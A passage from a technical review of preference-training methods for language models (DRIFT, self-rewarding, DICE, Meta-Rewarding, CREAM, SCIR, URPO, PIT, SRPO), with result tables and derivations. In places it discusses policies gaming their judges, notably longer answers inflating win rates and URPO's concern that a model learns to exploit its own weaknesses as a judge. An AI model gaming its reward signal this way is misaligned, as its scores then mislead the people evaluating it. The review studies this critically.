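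The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and on AlpacaEval 2.0. These are the results with all of the roughly 11,000 dissatisfied replies:

| Model | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.7 | 55.1 | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| After the 491 pairs | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.1% | 45.8% |
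| DRIFT, round 1 | 50.6 | 57.3 | 40.3% | 47.5% |
| DRIFT, round 2 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 42.7% | 44.9% |

The AlpacaEval columns give the length-controlled win rate. On WildBench, both models improved by about 3 points over the starting model, mostly during the DRIFT rounds. On AlpacaEval, most of the smaller model's gain came from training on the initial 491 pairs, and the larger model finished slightly below its score after training on those pairs. Wang and colleagues emphasise the win rate without length control, which rose more.

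In a longer run with the smaller model, the WildBench score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round, then fell to 51.2 in the fifth. SPIN and the paper's version of iterative DPO both peaked after one round. On WildFeedback, that version of iterative DPO didn't use a reward model either, but treated answers written with access to the user's complaint as better than answers written without it.

In a test on the UltraFeedback dataset, DRIFT also beat a version of iterative DPO that used a reward model on WildBench. After two rounds, DRIFT's score was 1.8 points higher for the smaller model and 4.5 points higher for the larger one. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, DRIFT was well ahead with the larger model but behind with the smaller one. The methods also differed in where their training answers came from. DRIFT kept dispreferred answers that GPT-4 had already scored, while iterative DPO generated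 both answers and ranked them with an off-the-shelf reward model. A better reward model might have changed the result.

Swamy and colleagues' analysis of SPIN suggests a partial explanation for how a policy can learn when its preferred answers are unjudged. With a linear loss, raising or lowering the probability of the policy's own samples has no effect on average. If the policy writes its preferred answers from the original prompt, the average update at the start of a round therefore comes entirely from making the stored, disappointing replies less likely. Wang and colleagues tested such a version, without the complaint or the instruction, and it did almost as well as the version that included them. DRIFT uses a logistic loss, which complicates the argument, but much of the learning probably comes from the stored replies.

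DRIFT generates new preferred answers in each round but reuses the same outside judgments, so it is weaker evidence for a self-sustaining loop than its repeated rounds suggest. Its theoretical guarantee also assumes that the new answers are better than the old ones often enough, which is harder to check when the replies come from a different model.

### What the experiments leave open about large models

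Most of these policies are small by current standards. The Pythia models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, wrote very short summaries, and trained for at most eight hours per run. Pang and colleagues trained the largest policy, Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, but did not compare their checker with a trained reward model. Tang and colleagues found that the gap between online and offline training persisted as they enlarged the policy, but warn that they didn't test state-of-the-art models.

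The simple-scorer explanation doesn't give a clear prediction for larger systems either. Swamy and colleagues expect a reward model to help more on tasks that require long-range planning, because judging the result may be much easier than producing it. They also expect its advantage to disappear with enough preference data. Developers of large models may have both harder tasks and more data, and the experiments don't show which would have the larger effect.

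The controls make these studies informative but also unlike large training projects. Researchers gave the policy and the reward model the same checkpoint and pairs, but a developer can train a reward model on more data or choose a different size. In the DP3O experiments, the true preferences came from a Bradley-Terry reward model, which suits a learned scorer of the same form. Human preferences that contain cycles could give a different result.

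A cleaner test would collect the same number of new outside judgments on the current policy's answers in every round. One run would use them to retrain a reward model, and the other would train the policy on them directly. None of these studies makes this comparison over several rounds, even with a small model.

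## Experiments in which the model judges its own answers

In self-rewarding training, the model being trained judges its own answers, so the loop doesn't need people, answer keys or other models to compare them. Yuan and colleagues introduced the procedure in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, and most later papers propose fixes for its flaws. All of these experiments rely on some outside information. In most of them, the model had already learned something about judging answers from human rankings or an earlier round of preference training.

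### The original experiment

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, which had only been pre-trained, and two small datasets drawn from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human-ranked answers. They used 3,200 prompts with top-ranked answers to teach the model to follow instructions, and 1,630 examples of judging to teach it to judge answers. Open Assistant contains rankings but no written judgments, so they had a fine-tuned model write a justification and a score for each answer. They kept only the judgments whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings.

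Under the judging prompt, the model writes a short justification and gives a score out of 5. An answer earns one point each for being relevant, covering much of the question, being useful, being clear and well organised in the style of an AI assistant, and showing expert knowledge without padding. With this prompt, a model trained only to follow instructions ordered 65.1% of answer pairs as people had, compared with 26.6% when it used another five-point prompt that described the scores as levels of quality.

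Each round of self-rewarding training then has five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts after seeing eight examples.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy grades each answer three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the updated policy starts the next round.

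*Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports three iterations, but the first is ordinary fine-tuning on the two seed datasets. The model judged its own answers only in the other two, which produced 3,964 and 6,942 preference pairs.

These rounds still used outside models. The prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on a large set of human preferences. The researchers also had Claude 2 compare checkpoints during DPO to decide when to stop training. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a loop can work without an outside judge to label its pairs, but not that it can work without any outside signal.

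### Better answers, slightly better judgments

GPT-4 judged the model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. To test the model's own judging, the researchers checked how often its scores put two held-out Open Assistant answers in the same order as the human rankings.

| Measure | After seed data | Self-labelled round 1 | Self-labelled round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
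| MT-Bench score out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Pairs ordered as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

GPT-4 also judged the models' answers to 256 other prompts. The model from the first self-labelled round won 55.5% of comparisons with its predecessor and lost 11.7%, and the rest were ties. The next round's model won 47.7% of comparisons with the first round's model and lost 12.5%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and saw the same trend.

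Judging improved much less. Before any training on judging examples, the model ordered 65.1% of pairs correctly. Training on seed examples based on human rankings added 13.6 points, and the two rounds of training on self-labelled data together added 3.0. The test set had only about 190 prompts with two or three answers each, so 3 points is perhaps 15 or 20 pairs.

The self-labelled pairs contained almost nothing that resembled a judging task. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at judging because it had become better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge. This explanation is plausible for a 70-billion-parameter model, but experiments with smaller models rarely found the same effect.

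### Labels from the implicit reward

A policy trained with DPO can also score its answers with its implicit reward instead of writing judgments. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. Their method, DICE, starts from a policy trained with one round of DPO on outside preferences. In each new round, the policy writes 16 answers to every prompt, and those with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form a preference pair. Scoring an answer requires only its probability under two models, which should take much less computation than writing several justifications.

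The raw implicit reward strongly favoured long answers. In the first round, the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the dispreferred ones. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to length:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

DICE searches for the value of α that makes the two groups of answers about equally long, which reduced the average difference to −21 characters. It also takes half of each round's pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the policy's original DPO training, so that the policy doesn't learn only from its own imperfect labels.

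The researchers ran two rounds on two models, Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and a version of Llama 3 (8 billion). The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| The policy's written judgments | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
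| DICE | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

Zephyr started at 12.7% and Llama 3 at 18.2%, so DICE raised them by 8.0 and 9.4 points. The comparison with written judgments is somewhat uneven because these models, unlike Yuan and colleagues' model, had no special training in judging. The researchers also chose β for each method and model by AlpacaEval score, so all the results are probably a little higher than they would be on a fresh test.

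Most of the benefit seems to depend on the length penalty. With neither the penalty nor the replayed data, one round of self-labelling raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 13.3%. Adding the penalty alone raised it to 18.9%, and adding the replayed data alone, to 15.9%. Doubling the penalty lowered the rate to 14.4% and shortened the average answer to 876 characters.

This pattern fits the theory that labels from a policy's own implicit reward add no new evidence about human preferences. The two additions do supply outside information. The penalty is based on the researchers' knowledge that length is a poor guide to quality, and the replayed pairs reuse earlier judgments from outside the model. Without these additions, the procedure is close to sharpening, which raises the probability of answers the policy already favours.

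Chen and colleagues also measured how often the implicit reward and a separate reward model agreed with GPT-4o on 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers. The implicit reward agreed 69.8% of the time and the separate model 62.4%, although both had the same starting checkpoint and training data. This appears to contradict Swamy and colleagues, who found that a separate reward model chose better summaries. However, the 500 pairs came from the dataset that DICE had built from the answers its length-corrected reward ranked highest and lowest. The implicit reward therefore gives the two answers in each pair unusually different scores, while the separate model may score them similarly. A random sample of pairs would give a fairer test.

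Chen and colleagues saw no sustained improvement beyond three rounds, and they warn that a poorly trained implicit reward can make the process collapse.

### When judging lags behind writing

In Yuan and colleagues' procedure, DPO trains the policy to write better answers but never directly trains it to judge them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) proposes that this is why progress stalls after a few rounds. It suggests also using the model as a meta-judge, which compares two of the model's own judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. These choices form preference pairs of judgments, which DPO trains on along with the usual pairs of answers.

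The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times, or about 385,000 judgments per round. The meta-judge then compared pairs of judgments on the answer whose scores varied most. It compared each pair in both orders, since it might favour whichever judgment came first.

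The researchers also controlled for length when they selected answers. For example, if the scores for a prompt run from 2.5 to 4.5 and the control parameter is 0.1, they treat every answer that scores at least 4.3 as equally good and choose the shortest as the preferred answer. They choose the longest answer that scores 2.7 or less as the dispreferred one. For comparison, they gave ordinary self-rewarding the same kind of length control. Both methods started at a length-controlled win rate of 25.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

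| Round | Self-rewarding with length control | With the meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The meta-judge version finished about 4 points ahead, but its lead had fallen from 2.3 points after the second round to 0.6 after the third. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, it scored 29.1% and the other version 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

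It is also unclear whether better judging produced the lead. The researchers collected 170 pairs of answers on which GPT-4 had given a consistent verdict. The untrained starting model agreed with GPT-4 on 56.0% of them. After four rounds, the model trained with a meta-judge agreed on 57.4% and the ordinary self-rewarding model on 53.0%. With 170 pairs, the standard error is nearly 4 points, so none of these models was clearly a better judge than the others. In a second test, each model picked its best and worst answers from a set of seven. GPT-4 agreed with the two trained models 64.5% and 64.4% of the time.

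The meta-judge got worse with training. After one round, it preferred the judgment with the higher score in 98% of comparisons, up from 63%. When two judgments gave the same score, it chose the one it read first 88% of the time, up from 48%. Training on these choices taught the judge to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they list the remaining bias as a significant limitation.

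If a judge needs training because its ability doesn't improve by itself, so does the added meta-judge, which received no training in comparing judgments.

### Noisy labels

Self-labelling can also go wrong when two answers are about equally good. The policy must still rank one above the other, and DPO then treats that arbitrary choice as certain. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tries to reduce this problem by measuring how stable the policy's rankings are from one round to the next.

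Their method has the policy write five answers to each prompt and ranks them by implicit reward, once with the current model and once with the model from the previous round. It then compares the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Five answers make ten pairs. If the rankings agree on eight and disagree on two, τ is 0.6. Rescaling τ to run from 0 to 1 gives a consistency rate *C* = (τ + 1)/2, which is 0.8 here, and the training loss is

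$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

The second term is the DPO loss with the labels swapped. With *C* at 0.8, the loss is lowest when the policy gives the preferred answer an 80% chance of winning. This corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39, so the target is finite, as with DP3O's softened labels.

The experiments used Llama 3 and Llama 2 models of roughly 7 billion parameters. The prompts included training questions, without their answers, from five tests of science, common sense and maths. The table gives average accuracy on these tests, which have known answers and so can be scored without a language model.

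| Labels | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 81.0% | 80.7% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Softened by a fixed amount | 80.9% | 81.3% | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Softened by consistency (CREAM) | 81.7% | 83.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| External reward model | 83.1% | 82.1% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

Llama 3 had an accuracy of 80.2% before these rounds and Llama 2 had 49.4%. Plain self-labelling barely helped Llama 3 and lowered Llama 2's accuracy by more than 9 points. Softer labels prevented this decline. Most of the benefit for Llama 2 came from softening the labels at all, since a fixed amount of softening, chosen by trying several values, did nearly as well as an amount based on the measured consistency rate. The algorithm also averages that rate over all prompts and applies it to every pair, so it doesn't soften the most doubtful labels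 more than the others.

The external reward model raised Llama 2's accuracy by 10 points, while CREAM raised it by about 1. Wang and colleagues used the tests' correct answers to improve the external model's scores, so it is more an upper limit than a normal competitor. With Llama 3, CREAM finished slightly ahead of the external reward model. Self-labelling thus compared better with good outside labels when the policy was already strong, as one would expect if the policy can draw only on what it knows.

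Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy, because a model that makes the same mistakes in every round would be perfectly consistent. In CREAM's second round with Llama 3, the consistency rate between successive models rose to 0.92, but ranking accuracy was no higher than 70%.

### When the model's two judges disagree

A self-rewarding policy can compare two answers by writing a judgment, and its preference can also be calculated from its implicit reward. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B on its written judgments for three rounds and checked how often the two methods agreed. In every round they disagreed on about half of all pairs, as would be expected by chance. The disagreement was nearly as high on pairs that the policy had just trained on. DPO makes the implicit reward follow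 the labels in those pairs, so the policy's written judgments must often have contradicted the labels it had given one round earlier.

The proposed fix, SCIR, trains the two methods to agree. For each pair of answers, it calculates the probability each method assigns to the first answer being better. When one method is at least 70% confident, an extra loss pulls the other towards it. DPO trains only on pairs where the two methods currently choose the same winner. To reduce other biases, SCIR averages the written judge's verdict over two prompts and both orders of the answers, and adds a length penalty in later rounds.

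Keeping only the labels on which the two methods agree can improve accuracy if the methods make different mistakes. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right 69% of the time when they agree. However, both methods use the same network, so they are likely to share some errors, such as a preference for long answers, which this filtering can't remove.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Mistral-7B.

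| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written judgments | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| External reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Both internal methods (SCIR) | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |

The model's written judgments produced no lasting gain. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can identify the better of two answers, they were right only about half the time, even excluding ties.

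SCIR outperformed the external reward model by a large margin, but the two runs differed in more than the source of their labels. SCIR relabels pairs throughout training, discards doubtful ones and corrects for length, while the run with the external model used ordinary DPO on labels fixed at the start of each round. The result therefore doesn't show that a policy's own judgments are better than those of a separate scorer. Testing an external reward model with the same relabelling and filtering would show whether the source of the labels or the way SCIR uses them matters more, but Zhou and colleagues did not run that test.

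Another problem, which arises even when every label is correct, is that the policy's best and worst answers to a prompt become more alike as it improves. DPO learns from the difference between the two, so similar answers give it little to learn from. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by taking the dispreferred answers from the original model and looking for preferred answers in the output of a model trained one step ahead. This keeps the answers in each pair very different, although the policy might then learn to recognise which model wrote an answer as well as which answer is better.

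### One model trained to write and to judge

Most of these repairs try to improve the policy's judging with signals from inside the model. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, argue that a policy can't learn to judge reliably this way and may learn to exploit its own weaknesses as a judge. They train one model to write and to judge at the same time, and they use outside preferences to train the judging. Everything happens in a single GRPO loop, which samples eight outputs for each prompt. The loop mixes three kinds of task:

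| Task | What the policy writes | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and coding problems | A solution | A program that checks it |
| Ranked answers from preference datasets | A score for each answer | Agreement with the outside ranking |
| Open prompts | An answer | The policy's own score for it |

In the ranking task, the policy reads a question with several answers and writes a score for each. Its reward is Kendall's τ between its scores *s* and the outside ranking *g*, where higher values of both mean better answers:

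$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sign}\left[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\right]$$

Four answers form six pairs. If the policy orders five of them correctly and one incorrectly, its reward is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With two answers, the reward is 1 for the right order, −1 for the wrong one and 0 for a tie. The policy therefore learns to judge by trial and error, just as it learns to solve maths problems. The outside rankings come from five public datasets and reflect the preferences of people and other language models.

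For an open prompt, the policy writes eight answers. A second prompt shows it all eight and asks for scores, which become the rewards. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so adding a point to every score has no effect on training. This protects the method from the overall rise in scores that weakened the judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, unless all the scores reach the maximum. As described, the method doesn't reward the grading text on open prompts, and only the ranking task directly trains the policy's judgment. Training adds open prompts after 100 steps, once the policy has had some practice at ranking.

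Lu and colleagues compared URPO with GRPO runs in which a separate, frozen reward model graded answers to the open prompts. They trained two such reward models on the same preference datasets. One gave each answer a single number, and the other, a generative reward model, read several answers together and wrote out scores as URPO does. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B with no prior fine-tuning.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average on maths tests |
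|---|---|---|
| None | 41.61 | 24.73 |
| GRPO with a single-number reward model | 36.40 | 32.08 |
| GRPO with a generative reward model | 42.24 | 32.66 |
| URPO | 44.84 | 35.66 |
| URPO without open prompts | 31.43 | 35.03 |
| URPO without maths and coding | 43.11 | 28.58 |

URPO beat the generative reward model by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and 3.0 on maths. The untrained model already scored 41.61 on AlpacaEval, so URPO improved on it by only about 3 points. Without self-graded prompts, the AlpacaEval score fell to 31.43.

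Self-grading explains less of the maths gain. A program checked the maths answers in every run, whichever model graded the open prompts. URPO also did almost as well on maths when the researchers left out the open prompts. The advantage may come from practice at ranking answers, which the other policies did not get. That would fit the finding in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) that practice at checking improves a model's own solutions.

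URPO's advantage over the generative reward model was more consistent on AlpacaEval than on maths. With a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model, URPO led by 3.0 points on AlpacaEval and 0.2 on maths. With Qwen3-8B, it led by 2.5 on AlpacaEval but trailed by 0.2 on maths. With a Llama 3.1 model that had extra training on reasoning, it led by 5.3 on AlpacaEval and 1.0 on maths. The researchers chose that model after reinforcement learning on the ordinary Llama 3.1 became unstable and its performance collapsed.

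One version of URPO also scored higher on RewardBench than the generative reward model it replaces, with 85.15 against 83.55. However, that version trained without open prompts, so it never graded its own answers for a reward. It is also the version that scored 31.43 on AlpacaEval, so the best results for judging and for writing come from different runs. A version that graded its own answers but trained without maths or coding scored 84.70 on RewardBench, so self-grading doesn't necessarily harm a model's judgment.

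When Lu and colleagues trained a model with URPO but left out the preference data, it scored only 62.39 on RewardBench, not far above its 57.22 before that training. They conclude that self-generated rewards are not enough to create a reliable judge, at least when training starts from a model that has only been pre-trained. URPO removes the separate reward model and its training stage, but it still uses outside preference data to train the policy to score answers.

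The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing one network. URPO's policy was trained on the preference data and its judge kept changing, while the other policies weren't trained on that data and their reward models stayed frozen. A closer comparison would train both policies on the ranking task and retrain the separate reward model during the run.

### What the win rates measure

Most of these gains are measured as win rates, with language models judging the answers. These models tend to rate longer answers higher, as do the judges used in training. A policy can therefore score higher by writing longer answers, even if they are no better.

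Zhou and colleagues applied ordinary self-rewarding to Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose in every round, from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round but fell to 24.0% by the third, losing most of that gain.

The same doubt applies to the original experiment. Yuan and colleagues reported raw win rates, and their model's answers more than doubled in length, which they acknowledge may have affected the results. Their own blind comparisons of answers to 50 prompts don't rule this out, since people may also prefer longer answers.

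Correcting for length does not remove other preferences that the model and GPT-4 share. The judging prompt in the original experiment gives a point for clear, well-organised answers that sound like an AI assistant, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* uses the same scoring scheme. If GPT-4 also favours this style, a policy can win more comparisons by adopting it. Some of that would be a real improvement, because clear answers are more useful, but a win rate can't separate better presentation from better content.

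Tests with known answers are harder to influence this way, and the results on them were weaker. In the original experiment, two rounds of self-labelling lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge science questions from 57.5% to 53.1%, and on GSM8K maths problems from 60.3% to 57.7%. SCIR more than doubled Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate, but its GSM8K accuracy stayed at about 36.5%. Yuan and colleagues point out that their training prompts bore little relation to such tests, so these results don't rule out real gains in everyday conversation. In CREAM's experiments, the training prompts included questions of the kind tested, and two rounds of self-labelling added 3.1 points for Llama 3 and 1.2 for Llama 2.

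## Experiments in training a model to revise its answers

Ordinary preference pairs can also teach a model to revise answers. The dispreferred answer serves as a draft and the preferred answer as a better version, so developers don't need to collect new data. Prompting alone is less reliable, at least for small models. In *ARIES*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters three different revision prompts, and the models often failed to improve their own answers or made them worse.

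Two methods use preference pairs to train a model to revise its answers. PIT (2023) fits an auxiliary reward model and then uses reinforcement learning, while SRPO (2024) trains the model with a single supervised loss.

### PIT: scoring the gap between two answers

In *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023) designed PIT, short for "implicit self-improvement", to replace written instructions for revising. When they asked a language model to make answers more helpful, it tended to add detail, which could take the answer off topic. Writing better instructions is hard, especially in specialist fields, but preference pairs already contain examples of what people consider an improvement.

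The researchers started from PaLM 2 Bison, a Google model, and split the pairs into thirds, one for each stage of training:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. The reviser reads a prompt and the dispreferred answer, and learns to write the preferred one.
2. Fitting the scorer. A second network reads the prompt and two answers together, and outputs one number for how much better the first answer is than the second.
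3. Reinforcement learning. The reviser rewrites drafts, and the scorer's number is its reward. A KL penalty keeps it close to the model from stage 1.

For a preferred answer *y_w* and a dispreferred answer *y_l*, the scorer should produce gaps in this order:

$$r(x, y_w, y_l) \;\ge\; r(x, y_w, y_w) \approx r(x, y_l, y_l) \;\ge\; r(x, y_l, y_w)$$

The loss applies the logistic function to five differences between these gaps. Without the pairs of identical answers, the scorer learned to ignore the draft and became an ordinary reward model. Including them penalizes such a scorer, because it gives the first two gaps the same value, while the loss is lower when the first is larger.

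An ordinary reward model could score the two answers separately and subtract one score from the other. Wang and colleagues decided against this because earlier work had found such scores unreliable among high-quality answers. On summaries, their scorer agreed with human labels 72.7% of the time, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model. On helpfulness, both agreed with human labels 65.6% of the time. Each test used only 128 examples.

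The third stage trains the reviser in two steps, first on drafts from the dataset and then on drafts from a policy that has already been through ordinary RLHF. The policy's drafts are harder to improve, since GPT-4 preferred them to the dataset's preferred answers 72% of the time. With both steps, the share of revisions that beat the draft was 14.0 percentage points higher than the share that lost to it. This margin fell to 4.4 points with only the first step and 0.2 points with only the second.

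The main comparison was with Self-Refine, which uses only prompting. The table gives the win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points. DeBERTa is a small reward model that was not used to train the reviser.

| Prompts | Comparison | GPT-4 | DeBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | PIT against the draft | 28.1 | 14.0 | – |
| Helpfulness | Self-Refine against the draft | 43.8 | 8.9 | – |
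| Helpfulness | PIT against Self-Refine | −3.9 | 3.7 | 23.5 |
| Reddit summaries | PIT against the draft | 20.3 | 7.2 | – |
| Instructions with several requirements | PIT against the draft | 33.6 | – | – |
| Instructions with several requirements | PIT against Self-Refine | 10.2 | – | – |

PIT and Self-Refine both improved on the drafts, but the judges disagreed about which gave more helpful answers. GPT-4 rated Self-Refine slightly higher, probably because it tends to give long, detailed answers higher ratings. DeBERTa scored PIT slightly higher, but it was trained on the same kind of preference data, so it may share PIT's biases. People judged 170 examples, with two annotators for each, and a disagreement counted as a tie. PIT won 80 of these comparisons and lost 40. The test was small, but a margin this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

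Revising an answer more than once added little. Wang and colleagues revised each answer five times and used DeBERTa's judgments to rate every version with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. On helpfulness, the rating rose from 921 for the drafts to 1,033 after one revision, then stayed between 1,016 and 1,036. On summaries, it rose from 900 to 1,022 after one revision and 1,049 after two, but fell to 985 after the fourth.

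PIT therefore learns revision from preference pairs alone, but it needs a separate reward model to do so. The full pipeline has two reward models, including the one used to train the original policy.

### SRPO: deriving one loss for writing and revising

*Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) introduces SRPO, a method that removes both the scorer and the reinforcement learning. The team developed it at the AI company Cohere, which later used it in training its Command A model. The derivation resembles that of DPO but involves two distributions: the policy π(*y*|*x*), which writes a draft *y*, and the reviser π†(*y*′|*y*,*x*), which reads the draft and writes a new answer *y*′.

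The objective sets the two against each other:

$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{\pi_\dagger}\; \mathbb{E}\left[P(y' \succ y \mid x)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\dagger \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The reviser is trained to write answers that judges prefer to the draft, and the policy is trained to write drafts that are hard to improve. Both are penalised for moving away from the reference model. The policy's penalty has a plus sign because the policy minimises the objective.

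For a fixed draft, finding the best reviser is the same problem as finding the best policy in RLHF, with the probability of beating the draft in place of the reward. It has the same kind of closed form:

$$\pi_\dagger^*(y' \mid y, x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid y, x)\, \exp\left(P(y' \succ y \mid x)/\beta\right)}{Z(y,x)}$$

To turn this into a loss, let ρ†(*y*′|*y*) be the logarithm of the reviser's probability divided by the reference model's. Taking logarithms gives *P*(*y*′ ≻ *y*) = βρ†(*y*′|*y*) + β log *Z*(*y*,*x*). The normaliser depends on the draft but not on the revision. An answer ties with itself, so *P*(*y* ≻ *y*) is 1/2, which gives a second equation with the same normaliser. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

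$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \beta\left[\rho_\dagger(y' \mid y) - \rho_\dagger(y \mid y)\right]$$

This equation is enough to train a reviser. Bringing in the policy takes one more step. Putting the best reviser back into the objective leaves a cost of β log *Z*(*y*,*x*) for each draft, which is high when the draft is easy to improve. The best policy is therefore proportional to π_ref(*y*|*x*)/*Z*(*y*,*x*), so the normaliser can be written in terms of the policy. Doing this for both orders of a pair and subtracting gives

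$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\left[\rho_\dagger(y' \mid y) - \rho_\dagger(y \mid y') + \rho(y') - \rho(y)\right]$$

where ρ(*y*) is the same log ratio for the policy. Choi and colleagues print this equation with the signs of the two policy terms reversed, but their training loss has them the right way round.

The last step replaces each probability with the annotator's label and penalises the squared error. The two equations give two losses:

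$$\mathcal{L}_\dagger = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \beta\left[\rho_\dagger(y_w \mid y_l) - \rho_\dagger(y_l \mid y_l)\right]\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \beta\left[\rho_\dagger(y_w \mid y_w) - \rho_\dagger(y_l \mid y_w)\right]\right)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{joint}} = \left(\beta\left[\rho_\dagger(y_w \mid y_l) - \rho_\dagger(y_l \mid y_w) + \rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\right] - 1\right)^2$$

The first part of the reviser loss teaches the model to replace a bad draft with the better answer, and the second part teaches it to keep a good draft. SRPO minimises αL† + (1 − α)L_joint, with α between 0 and 1. The same language model writes a draft when the prompt contains only the question and revises when the prompt also contains an example answer.

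### What the derivation assumes

DPO needs the Bradley-Terry model to connect rewards to comparisons, whereas SRPO starts from the probability that annotators prefer one answer to another. The derivation doesn't require that probability to come from a difference between two scores, because the reviser takes the draft as input and can rank the alternatives differently for each draft. SRPO can also handle disagreement among annotators, because if two-thirds of them prefer one answer, the squared error is smallest when the predicted probability is two-thirds.

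Another theoretical advantage of SRPO is that its ideal solution doesn't depend on how often each answer appears in the dataset. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with three answers, here called D, E and F. F is the best, since it beats D 70% of the time and E 75%, while D beats E 99% of the time. When they sampled the answers evenly to make 10,000 pairs, DPO, IPO and SRPO all favoured F. They then made E 70% of the sampled answers. D now had the highest average win rate, 81% against F's 71%, because it faced E so often. DPO and IPO switched to D, but SRPO still favoured F.

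In this example, with β at 1 as in the experiment, SRPO's formula for the best policy gives F a probability of 39%, only slightly higher than D's 36%.

SRPO's independence from the mix of data holds only if the equations are true for every pair of possible answers. If a dataset never includes some kinds of answer, the loss doesn't enforce the equations for them. And if the network can't fit all the pairs it does see, training allows larger errors on rare pairs to reduce errors on common ones, so the mix of data matters again. Even with three answers and 10,000 comparisons, SRPO's probabilities shifted slightly between the two datasets. A real prompt has a practically unlimited number of possible answers and often just one labelled pair. The claim that SRPO is completely robust to the dataset therefore applies to its ideal solution, not to a trained network.

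### SRPO's results

In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They then tested how well the training carried over to a different kind of text by having the model summarise news articles from the XSum dataset. GPT-4 compared these summaries with human-written ones. After five revisions, SRPO won 90% of the comparisons, 15 points more than DPO. Its win rate rose with revision, while the DPO and IPO models, which had not been trained to revise, gained nothing from seeing their own drafts.

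On Reddit posts, the kind of text used in training, SRPO did best after four revisions, but its lead was smaller. This fits the theory, which predicts the largest benefit when test answers differ from the training data. However, part of the gap on XSum may simply come from the DPO and IPO models summarising the wrong text. In one published example, they responded to an article about ornaments on graves by summarising an unrelated court case.

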